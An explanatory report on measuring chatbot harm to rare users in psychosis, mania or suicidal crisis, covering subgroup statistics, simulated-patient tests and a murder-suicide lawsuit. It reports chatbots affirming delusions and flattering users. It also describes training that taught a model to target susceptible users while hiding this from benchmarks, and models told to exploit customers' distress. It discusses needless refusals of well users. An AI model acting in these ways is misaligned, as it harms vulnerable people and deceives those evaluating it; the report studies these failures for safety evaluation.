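# Measuring chatbot harms that fall on rare, vulnerable users

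## What psychosis, mania and suicidality are, and how a chatbot can do harm

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that answer written messages in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text. The model composes its reply piece by piece, with an element of chance, so the same message can get different replies. Chatbot makers offer them as general assistants, but people also turn to them when frightened or distressed. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that millions of people now use chatbots for emotional support, relationship advice or company, while mental-health care is scarce, with a worldwide median of 13 mental-health workers per 100,000 people.

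*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) grants that many of the benefits of chatbots are real, but it also describes a minority of users who seem to drift, over days or weeks, into delusions or a suicidal crisis. People in such states are vulnerable users because their mental state makes a given reply more dangerous to them than to most people. Harm to them is hard to measure because they are few. A chatbot can treat nearly everyone well and still seriously harm this group, and a tester who looks only at its typical replies will miss that harm.

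### The clinical states and how they look in text

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. A person in psychosis may hear voices that others don't hear, think and speak in ways that others cannot follow, or have delusions. A delusion is a firmly held belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence and that their culture or religion does not explain. This resistance to correction distinguishes a delusion from an ordinary mistake. Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, severe depression, some drugs and some physical illnesses can all cause psychosis.

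Weilnhammer and colleagues built their profiles of users with psychosis around a heightened sense of threat and aberrant salience, the experience that neutral events carry a special meaning. In a chat, such a user might write that number plates keep repeating a private code, or ask for help decoding a neighbour's laundry. The writing can be muddled or entirely lucid. Often the delusion lies behind a practical question, such as how to find a hidden microphone, which a person with a real stalker might also ask.

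Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and unusual energy, which usually must last at least a week to be diagnosed. People in a manic episode sleep very little without feeling tired, talk fast, jump between ideas and greatly overestimate their abilities. They may spend or invest money they do not have. Some also become psychotic. A clinician can hear rapid speech and see pacing, but a chatbot has only the user's words. Signs in the text include long messages in quick succession, jumps between subjects, a grand scheme that has to start tonight, and irritation at even mild doubt. A stronger sign is a user saying they have slept two hours since Sunday and have never felt clearer. However, someone who is not manic but is about to launch a company might write in much the same way.

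Suicidal ideation means thinking about ending one's life. It ranges from a passive wish not to wake up to an active wish to die by suicide. Suicidal planning begins when the person works out how, when or where, or starts to make arrangements. Clinicians treat planning as more urgent than ideation alone, although some people act on impulse without a plan. A user may state ideation explicitly or only imply it, for example by saying their family would be better off without them. Messages about planning can sound calmer, such as a request to polish a farewell letter or a question about who will take the dog.

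Morrin reproduces a test showing that a message may contain only a slight sign of suicide risk. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, was told to act as a therapist. It received a message from someone who had just lost a job and who then asked a factual question that any tourist might ask. Together, the two sentences hint at suicide. GPT-5 supplied the facts. Under the scoring criteria, it should have noticed the hint, withheld the information and responded to the distress.

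### How a reply that suits most people can do harm

When a user has a delusion, a chatbot that takes their account at face value gives the belief the outside confirmation it had lacked, although such agreement is usually polite and saves time. The chatbot may also add new details that the user can later build on. It can strengthen a delusion, or direct it at a particular person, without having invented it.

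With mania, the danger comes more from the chatbot's competence. An encouraging assistant that drafts a resignation letter, fills in a loan application and writes the announcement helps the person act sooner on an impulse, and the act can't be undone. Friends who raise doubts at least slow the person down, and the manic episode may end before the person acts.

Help with preparing for death may consist of ordinary services, such as editing a letter or organising documents, that are harmful only because of their purpose. Dependence develops more slowly. A chatbot is always available, rarely sounds impatient and will talk about the user for as long as they like. Someone who is lonely and unwell may come to prefer it to other people, who then have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong. Morrin lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from human contact among the harms that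 can develop even when no single reply is overtly unsafe.

Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that validation and empathy, which people normally consider helpful, can strengthen the mechanism of an illness. They call this repeated pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. Their evidence comes from conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users, which were language models playing people with a given condition and aim. The chatbots' behaviour received the highest concern scores when the simulated user had psychosis or mania, and significantly lower scores when the simulated user was a psychologically healthy adult making the same kinds of request. Because the researchers told the simulated patients to try to provoke bad replies, the scores can be used to compare kinds of user but not to estimate how often such replies occur in ordinary use.

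In an invented example, two people send a chatbot the same message: "I've finally worked it out. I'm quitting tomorrow and putting everything I have into this. My family don't get it." Both receive the same reply: "That takes real courage. You know yourself better than anyone, and they may just need time to catch up. Shall we draft your resignation letter?" The first person has spent two years planning a bakery, has a lease and a year's savings, and is glad of the encouragement. The second had the idea on Tuesday, has not slept since, and plans to put in the mortgage money too. With the second person, the chatbot has dismissed the family's alarm as a failure to understand and offered to help with the first irreversible step. The two users can't be told apart from the message alone, but the chatbot could have asked how long they had been planning this, which the baker could have answered in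 ten seconds.

A chatbot may also do harm by refusing to talk. Some models end the conversation abruptly when suicide comes up. Morrin cites psychotherapy research that associates poorer outcomes with treatment ending too early or against the patient's wishes, and crisis-line research showing that a lost connection can interrupt a conversation that was helping. None of this research studied chatbots, so it is a reason to check how a chatbot ends conversations, but it doesn't prove that refusals harm users.

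### Behaviour, exposure and outcome

Figures about chatbot harm can describe the model's behaviour, users' exposure or clinical outcomes. Behaviour is what the model writes. Testers usually score it against a rubric, a written set of criteria, and a failure is a reply or conversation that the rubric counts as harmful or unsafe. Exposure is how many real users receive those failures, how often and for how long. The clinical outcome is what then happens to the person, which may be a firmer delusion, a hospital admission, self-harm, death or nothing.

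A chatbot's failure, a user's exposure to it and harm to that user do not always occur together. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to a simulated user in a laboratory, it has failed, but no real person has been exposed. A real user may read the same reply, find it silly and close the window unharmed. A person may also die by suicide after conversations in which the chatbot made no mistake.

Suppose 10,000 vulnerable users each have 20 conversations a month with a chatbot that fails in 2% of them. That makes 200,000 conversations and 4,000 failures a month. The number of people who come to harm also depends on how much each failure raises the chance of a bad outcome. If it raises the chance by one in ten, the chatbot causes 400 bad outcomes a month, but with the same failure rate and an added chance of one in ten thousand, it causes about one every two and a half months.

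Researchers cannot get that missing figure from chat logs. Morrin points out that two users can write similar things while one is agitated and rigid and the other is calm and open to doubt, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Others write in ways that seem detached from reality but are no danger to anyone. Morrin therefore wants researchers to assess users as well as transcripts: how sure users are of their belief after a conversation, whether they would still consider evidence against it, how strong their urge to continue is, and how they sleep that night. For graver outcomes, Morrin proposes that researchers link transcripts donated by consenting patients to health records of admissions and self-harm. Until such studies exist, a low failure rate is encouraging about a model's behaviour but only indirect evidence about its users' health.

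### Messages, conversations, users and weeks

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as a sign of crisis, the share depends on whether it is measured across users, conversations or messages. Imagine a service with a million users, each of whom has ten conversations a week and writes five messages in each. In one week, a thousand of them go through a crisis. For each of these people, signs of it appear in two messages, both in the same conversation.

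| Unit | Showing signs of crisis | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in the week | 2,000 | 50 million | 1 in 25,000 |
| Conversations in the week | 1,000 | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Users in the week | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Users in a year, if different people are in crisis each week | 52,000 | 1 million | about 1 in 19 |

A company trying to reassure the public could quote the first row, a campaigner could quote the last, and both would be accurate. OpenAI reports prevalence by both users and messages. The last row also assumes that the people in crisis change from week to week, which weekly data cannot confirm. If the same thousand people stay in crisis all year, the yearly share remains 1 in 1,000, and the problem is a small group with very long exposure.

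Heavy use can have the opposite effect, making people in crisis a larger share of messages than of users. Suppose only 100 of the million users are in crisis, but each writes 1,000 messages about it in the week. They then account for about 0.2% of all messages but 0.01% of users. Mania and compulsive use both make this pattern likely, so a count of messages may reflect how much a few people write more than how many are unwell.

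The failure rate also depends on whether it is counted per reply, per conversation or per user. If each reply to a vulnerable user has an independent chance *p* of being a failure, a conversation with *n* replies contains at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, a conversation of 40 replies has about a 33% chance of containing a failure, and a user who has ten such conversations has a 98% chance of seeing at least one. Independence is a simplification. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, and more steeply in mania and psychosis, so a failure rate measured on opening replies will probably understate the rate in long conversations.

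Tests miss some harms entirely when they grade too small a unit. Morrin argues that the basic unit should be the whole dialogue, because a test that grades only the last message misses the earlier exchanges in which a conviction hardens. Many multi-turn tests stop after about five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Lost sleep may not show in any single conversation, so an evaluator would need to follow the user across the week to see it.

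### A case before the courts

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, lived with his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. Police said that in early August 2025 he killed her and then himself. In December Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in a California state court. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) described it as the first wrongful death suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide.

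Some of the chatbot's behaviour can be seen because Soelberg posted several hours of video of himself scrolling through his chats. According to Collins and colleagues, ChatGPT told him in these chats that he was not mentally ill, affirmed his suspicion that people were conspiring against him and said he had a divine purpose. The public chats contain no specific conversation about killing his mother or himself.

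The estate also alleges that ChatGPT never suggested a mental health professional, that OpenAI had instructed the model not to challenge false premises, and that the company squeezed months of safety testing into one week before it released GPT-4o, the version at issue, in May 2024. OpenAI's spokesperson called the situation heartbreaking and did not address the merits. The videos cannot settle the first claim because they show only what Soelberg chose to film, and the estate says that OpenAI has declined to provide the full history. Lawyers for Soelberg's own estate, which is suing separately in federal court, allege in Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut* that he asked ChatGPT for a clinical evaluation and received a "Delusion Risk Score" of "Near zero".

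OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause that second suit in favour of the state case. Chief U.S. District Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to Hagens Berman. He decided only that the two suits could proceed at the same time, and did not find that ChatGPT caused either death. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. The behaviour at issue overlaps, but causation must be proved separately for each death.

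The state case is one of many. *Order Re* (2026), a court order on whether to coordinate the ChatGPT suits, lists it as First County Bank v. OpenAI, after the executor of Adams's estate. In August 2026 the coordinated litigation had only reached the appointment of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By December there were 33 suits, and the parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product, which could be subject to strict liability for defects, or a service, as OpenAI maintains (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

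Even if a court accepts all the alleged replies as genuine, it will have to ask what Soelberg would have done without them. The estate of his mother, Adams, itself describes him as already mentally unstable when he encountered the chatbot. Case series from hospitals cover more patients, but it is just as hard to tell from them what would have happened without a chatbot. A count of harmed users would also leave out Adams, who had never used ChatGPT, according to her estate.

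## Why average scores miss harm to a small group

A safety test usually reduces many conversations to one figure, the share in which the target model (the chatbot under test) failed. Because that figure is an average, a group of users affects it only in proportion to the group's size.

### What a small group adds to the total

Suppose each user has one conversation with the chatbot, and an evaluator sorts the users into groups. Call the first group's share of all users *w*₁, and call the share of its conversations in which the model fails *f*₁, its subgroup failure rate. The overall failure rate *F* is then

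*F* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + *w*₃*f*₃ + …

with one term for each group. Now take just two groups. People in a psychotic or manic state make up 0.07% of users, roughly the weekly share that OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives for possible signs of such emergencies. Say the model fails with 30% of them and with 0.1% of everyone else, both invented rates. Then

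*F* = 0.0007 × 0.30 + 0.9993 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00021 + 0.00100 = 0.00121, or about 0.12%.

So a model that fails with almost one in three people in crisis scores as 99.88% safe. If its developer halves the failure rate in the small group, *F* falls from 0.121% to 0.110%, or about 0.01 percentage points. Cutting the failure rate among everyone else from 0.1% to 0.08% would lower *F* by about twice as much. An update could double the small group's failure rate to 60% and still lower *F* to 0.112% if the rate for everyone else fell to 0.07%. A team that always released the version with the lower *F* would release this update.

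Drug safety researchers call the underlying problem effect modification. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) explain in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that this means a drug's effect on some harm differs with a third factor, such as age, genes or another illness. A study that does not look for these differences reports the average effect and can mask them. Hammad and colleagues want researchers to report the result at every level of the factor instead of adjusting the differences away.

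### How many conversations a test needs

Even an evaluator who knows about the small group will include few of its members in a random sample. A sample of 10,000 users contains about seven people in a psychotic or manic state. The chance that a random user is in that state and gets a failure is 0.0007 × 0.30, or 0.00021. The chance that the whole sample contains no such failure is therefore (1 − 0.00021)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 12%. A typical test would find two failures in this group, mixed in with about ten among everyone else.

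Measuring the rate takes far more users than noticing a problem. To pin down a failure rate *f* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *f*(1 − *f*) / *d*²

users from the group. For a 30% rate and a margin of 5 points, that gives 323. Finding 323 of them by random sampling means going through 323 / 0.0007 users, or about 460,000. A clinician who spent five minutes on each transcript would need some 38,000 hours. Evaluators can instead seek out or simulate such users and weight the results back to their true share, which is far cheaper.

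### What a test with no failures proves

Suppose a test of *n* independent conversations turns up no failure at all. The true failure rate *p* need not be zero, since a model with a small *p* will often get through. If each conversation fails with probability *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

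For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 810 conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.37%, or 1 in 270. After 50,000, it could still be as high as 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000.

The bound holds only for the kind of user in the sample. If the 50,000 conversations come from 50,000 random users, about 35 of those users are in a psychotic or manic state, so the bound for that group is 3/35, or 8.6%. The same clean record that limits the overall failure rate to 1 in 17,000 is therefore consistent with the model failing with one in twelve of the people most at risk. A random sample of 810 users more often than not contains nobody from the group.

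A test that records no failures may also have missed some. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns against reading "zero events detected" as proof of safety, and advises checking how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked. If a judge, the model or clinician who scores the replies, catches only half of all failures, a clean record supports an upper bound on the failure rate of 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

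The usual error bar is uninformative when a test finds no failures. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a pass-or-fail score as √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*), where *f* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of conversations. With no failures, the standard error is zero, which implies complete certainty whether the test had ten conversations or ten thousand. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against all formulas of this kind for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and many tests on vulnerable users are that small.

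### Why repeated runs count for less

An evaluator might reach 810 conversations by writing 30 profiles of people in crisis and running each one 27 times. The rule of three does not apply as it would to conversations with 810 different people, because all 27 runs of a profile share a life story, a delusion and a way of writing. If the model handles that story well once, it will probably handle it well again, so the 27th run adds little evidence about how it would respond to other patients.

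Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models. The design effect is 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of runs per profile and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same profile. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives a rough count of independent runs. With 30 profiles run 27 times each and *ρ* at 0.5, the design effect is 14, so the 810 runs are worth about 58 independent ones. If no run shows harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is then about 5% instead of 0.37%. If all runs of a profile end the same way, the 810 runs are worth only 30, and the bound is about 10%.

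Miller shows why more runs cannot fix this. A score is uncertain partly because replies vary from run to run and partly because it depends on which questions the evaluator happened to choose. Repeated runs reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. Correcting for clusters also works poorly when there are few of them, and thirty profiles fall below the common minimum of about 50 that *GYROval* cites.

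The repeated runs are still useful for some purposes. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Twenty-seven runs measure quite well how a model treats these 30 invented patients, but how well the evaluator can estimate its treatment of other patients depends mostly on how many more profiles they write.

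### Scores that can show the tail

The most direct remedy is to publish the subgroup rates *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on separately. In the worked example, the reader would see 30% and 0.1% instead of 0.12%. But someone has to define the groups and identify who belongs to each, and each group needs its own few hundred conversations.

The judge also has to know who the user is, or it will misgrade replies to vulnerable users. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had a language model grade chatbots' health and finance advice, once without any information about the user and once with a profile. Without the profile, the advice scored 5 out of 7 ("safe"). With it, the same advice scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability. In a second experiment, they put facts about the user into the question, and the gap did not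 fully close. They did not check the grades against human experts, and vulnerability here meant things like debt, isolation or chronic illness, so the size of the gap may not carry over to psychosis.

A regulator who wants one number might take the worst-group rate, max(*f*₁, *f*₂, …). With this measure, gains among the majority can't offset failures in the worst-off group. But the maximum of many noisy estimates tends to overstate the true maximum. If a model has a true failure rate of 5% in each of 20 groups and is tested on 40 conversations in each, there is a 63% chance that at least one group will show a failure rate of 12.5% or more. The worst-group rate also doesn't reflect how large the group is or how bad its failures are.

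To take account of severity, an evaluator can borrow conditional value at risk from finance. Each conversation *i* gets a harm score *Sᵢ*, the evaluator picks out the worst share *α* of them, and the measure is the mean score within that share:

CVaR = average of *Sᵢ* over the worst *α* of conversations.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) prefers the average of the worst fraction *α* of outcomes to a percentile, because a percentile marks where the tail begins but doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are. The choice of *α* is fairly arbitrary. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) averages the worst 20% of runs, while *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) averages the worst 5%.

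Abhishek and his co-authors scored 11 models on 901 prompts about socially sensitive subjects and argue that averages hide large differences in the tail. In their best example, which compares two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean harm score than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 against 0.46) but a somewhat worse tail score (3.78 against 3.50). Apart from that pair, the 11 models rank in the same order by mean and by tail, so the results as a whole support their argument less well than they suggest.

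Conditional value at risk has a more basic weakness, which is that it can still hide harm to rare users. Even if every user in a psychotic or manic state landed in the worst 5% of conversations, they would make up only 1.4% of that group and have little effect on its average. The measure is also only useful with graded scores. With pass or fail scores and a failure rate *F* below *α*, it equals *F*/*α*, which only rescales the ordinary average. In the worked example, it is 0.121% divided by 5%, or 2.4%, which is 20 times the ordinary average.

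Grading severity can greatly change how safe a chatbot appears. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) counted red flags in simulated crisis conversations. If a single flag counted as a failure, Claude Sonnet 5, the safest system tested, would have failed 46.7% of them. It raised five or more flags in only 10%, compared with 58% to 95% for companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner.

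The measures so far mostly concern differences between users. Replies to the same message also vary, and worst of *k* captures that. If *p* is the elicitation probability, the chance that one fixed input produces the unwanted behaviour in a single sample, then the chance of at least one failure in *k* samples has the same form as for a conversation of *k* replies:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. With one reply per request, generated by always choosing the most likely next piece of text, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. When replies are scored on a scale, an evaluator can use the expected lowest score among *k* replies. *A Novel Evaluation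 Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) did this for clinical questions, and at *k* = 10 the most consistent model's scores fell by about a third and the least consistent model's by two thirds.

Worst of *k* depends heavily on the choice of *k*. If a reply has any chance *p* of failing, at least one failure is nearly certain once *k* is large enough. When *p* is 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is 1% for ten samples and 63% for a thousand. The ranking of models can also change with *k*. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per request, and less safe after that. No single user draws 10,000 replies to one message, but a large service may well send that many to people who write much the same thing. For *n* different inputs, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, multiply the chances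 of avoiding failure on each one, so the risk of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). At the scale of a popular chatbot this risk is close to 1 for almost any behaviour, so it is more useful to estimate how many failures to expect.

That leads to the expected number of people harmed. With *N* users, and *h* for the chance that a failure injures the person who receives it,

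expected number harmed = *N*(*w*₁*f*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂*h*₂ + …).

In the worked example, a million users produce 210 failures with people in a psychotic or manic state and about 1,000 with everyone else. Suppose a failure harms one in a hundred of the first group and one in a hundred thousand of the second. The first group then accounts for 17% of the failures but more than 99% of the harm. Halving its failures barely changes the average score, but it cuts the expected number of people harmed almost in half. That expected number is the measure closest to what a developer or regulator cares about, but it is also the hardest to trust because it depends on *h*, the chance that a failure causes harm, which cannot be determined from chat logs.

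### A model that learned to single out the susceptible

In the worked example, the model treats its users unequally by accident. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can also produce unequal treatment without changing scores on standard tests. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its maker had already trained to be safe, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge, such as taking drugs or stealing. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice. A minority, whose background described them as gullible or over-dependent on the therapist, gave good ratings when it encouraged the urge.

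Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise it, and encouraged the susceptible users while still advising the rest properly. Nobody had asked for this, but training rewarded approval, and treating the two kinds of user differently earned the most approval. The model still recognised the minority when the researchers removed descriptions such as "gullible".

Williams and colleagues then ran standard benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ from the original model's, probably because the benchmarks contained nothing resembling the users who set off the behaviour. In the group-weighted formula, the susceptible group's share of the test was zero, so a benchmark ten times as large would also have missed the group. Mixing ordinary safety data into the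 training was arguably worse than doing nothing, because it improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful replies.

The researchers simulated the users and decided what those users would approve of. The models were also small. The largest, from Google's Gemma 2 family, had 27 billion parameters. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can teach a model to target a minority, but it provides little evidence of how often this has happened in commercial chatbots.

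The following year, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) provided evidence from real users. The team trained a model partly to earn the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. In a live test, the version trained to weight hearts most heavily received 28% more of them. The predicted number of hearts tended to fall as safety scores rose, and some versions began signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!". This conflict between approval and safety is a weaker finding than the targeting of a minority, but the same conflict led to targeting in the simulation.

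OpenAI met a related problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names a new training signal based on users' thumbs up and down as one likely contributor. Before the launch, offline tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the average results and released the update. It began to withdraw the update four days after the release started.

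The most recent study, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), finds that targeting can also come from a hidden instruction. It gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant and told them to steer the customer towards an option they would not otherwise recommend. Without the instruction, one assistant recommended a $420 airline refund in all 20 samples. When told to promote a $150 voucher instead, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the option they were told to, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to do it. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted it in at most 2.1% of replies.

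Jiang and colleagues detected the targeting by comparing subgroups directly. They sent each message in two versions that differed by one sentence. For instance, one version said "I feel very anxious about this and cannot think straight", and the other said the customer was calm. When the goal was stated openly, distress raised exploitation by 6.7 percentage points across the nine open models, beyond any difference between distressed and calm customers without the goal. But customers who said they did not understand the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they did. Although the choices concerned refunds and insurance, and nobody in the scenarios was psychotic, the paired design would work well in a test with users in crisis.

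### The objection from the many who benefit

A chatbot provider might fairly object that focusing on rare harms leaves out the many people whom chatbots help. A developer judged only on its worst cases can easily improve its score by making the model refuse to answer. Abhishek and colleagues concede that a low harm score in their own tests may reflect refusal or deflection instead of a safe answer.

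The objection is stronger because so few users are affected. Suppose 700 of a million users are in a psychotic or manic state, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 630 people correctly and about 10,000 by mistake. If the chatbot refuses to answer everyone flagged, it turns away about 16 well people for each person in crisis. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

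These numbers are a reason to avoid a bad remedy, though, not a reason to leave the tail unmeasured. An evaluator can report the harm alongside what users lose when it is prevented. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) does something similar by reporting the distribution of harm scores over 700 dangerous prompts, up to the 99th percentile, alongside the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks. Those tasks include school arithmetic and sorting news stories, so they would not show whether users had lost a comforting conversation. A chatbot that people use for support would need a measure of that as well. The figures below are invented, and the third version asks flagged users a question, such as how long they have been planning this, before it decides how to help.

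| Per million users | Present version | Refuses everyone flagged | Asks a question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | 0.121% | 0.102% | 0.106% |
| Failures with users in psychosis or mania | 210 | 21 | 56 |
| Needless refusals of other users | 10,000 | 20,000 | 11,000 |

The version that refuses does better on the first two rows but worse on the third. Compared with asking a question, it prevents 35 more failures but turns away 9,000 more people who were in no danger. Which is better depends on how much harm a failure does and how much a refusal does. People will disagree about that, but these are the right numbers to compare. The table still overstates the benefit of refusal, because it counts a flagged user in crisis as safe once the chatbot stops talking. Abrupt endings may hurt that group too, and the table should count them in a separate row.

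## How simulated users in crisis are built and tested

Random sampling finds too few people in psychosis to test a chatbot with, and sending such people to one just to see whether it fails them would be unethical. Evaluators therefore simulate them, and the score depends on many choices about who the simulated person is and how they behave.

Four recent projects made those choices differently. Weilnhammer and colleagues, whose conversations with nine chatbots came up earlier, published their method, SIM-VAIL, in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, released a much larger evaluation the same month. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that covers only suicide risk. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported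 cases of harm. In the table, a turn is one message from the user plus the chatbot's reply.

| Project | Simulated users | Conditions | Conversations | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 30 profiles | Psychosis, mania, depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder, insecure attachment | 810 | At most 10 turns |
| Transluce | 157 | Suicidal ideation, psychosis, mania | Over 50,000 | About 10 turns on average |
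| Belli and colleagues | 100 | Suicide risk | 200 per chatbot | At most 30 turns |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | 2,160 scenarios | Addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis, suicide | 8,640 | About 18 turns on average |

### Who the user is and what they want

A simulated user begins as a written brief. For SIM-VAIL, three psychiatrists wrote the briefs from standard clinical accounts of five conditions: psychosis, mania, depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), and insecure attachment. In OCD, unwanted thoughts drive a person to repeated checking or requests for reassurance. Insecure attachment is a strong fear that other people will leave. Suicidality has no brief of its own and comes up mainly through depression.

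Briefs based on a theory of each illness make it easy to compare conditions, but they tend to produce textbook patients. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users only approximate real patients, whose symptoms also vary with age, schooling, language and culture.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues built their scenarios from reported cases, three for each of six conditions. They had GPT-5 reduce each case to what the chatbot did and what happened to the person. GPT-5 then rewrote each case for 24 kinds of people (four age groups, two sexes and three income levels), five times each, which gives 18 × 24 × 5 = 2,160 scenarios. Each scenario includes a kind of failure that somebody has reported. But all of them derive from 18 cases, some of which rest on the claims of a family or a lawsuit, and any harm that nobody has reported is missing.

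The rewriting added less variety than one might expect from the total. Age, sex and income together accounted for 3.1% of the variation in how well the chatbots did, compared with 96.1% for the choice of chatbot, the type of harm and the stage of the crisis. Elderly users had the largest disadvantage, with odds of a helpful reply 23.5% lower than those of other adults. In *the chatbot delusion crisis*, Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, described simulation as a first step while better data and good studies of real people are lacking.

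People with the same illness go to a chatbot for different reasons, so each SIM-VAIL user also has one of six aims: to have a belief confirmed, to get permission or help for a risky step, to get reassurance that lets them avoid something they fear, to make the chatbot their main emotional support, to hear that their symptoms are not serious, or to have their illness admired. Combining these aims with five conditions gives 30 profiles. In the profile that combines mania with a risky step, the user is excited about a sudden career change or a large bet, treats it as obviously right, and invites the chatbot to keep up the momentum.

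This grid lets researchers tell whether failures come from the condition, the aim or a particular pairing of the two. But it weights every pairing equally, however rare it is in real life, and it leaves out the manic user who only wants help with a spreadsheet.

### How much danger there is, and how much the user admits

VERA-MH sets each simulated user's suicide risk directly. Clinicians at Spring Health, a mental-health company, decided that 30 of the 100 users would be at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none. This guarantees far more high-risk users than a random sample would. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per user, so each chatbot has 60 conversations with high-risk users. By the rule of three, a chatbot that fails in none of the 60 could still have a failure rate of 5% among such users, or 10% if the two conversations with each user always end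 the same way.

The simulated users also differ in how openly they disclose suicidal thoughts. Without this variation, a test would mostly measure how chatbots respond to plain statements, which are the easiest to recognise. But if a chatbot notices a hint and the user then denies any suicidal thoughts, the judge does not score whether the chatbot guided the user to human care. Morrin observes that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, which is a reason to score this in those conversations too.

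Belli and colleagues assigned the other traits, such as isolation, money trouble, past suicidal thoughts and access to care, randomly and independently, which lets researchers separate the effect of isolation from the effect of poverty. In real patients these problems tend to occur together, so some of the 100 combinations will be unusual and some common ones will be underrepresented, although clinicians checked the final list. The team left out race and kept the users' names from the simulating model because the model might have played a stereotype. As a result, the test cannot show whether a chatbot treats people of different races differently.

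### Instructions to the simulating model

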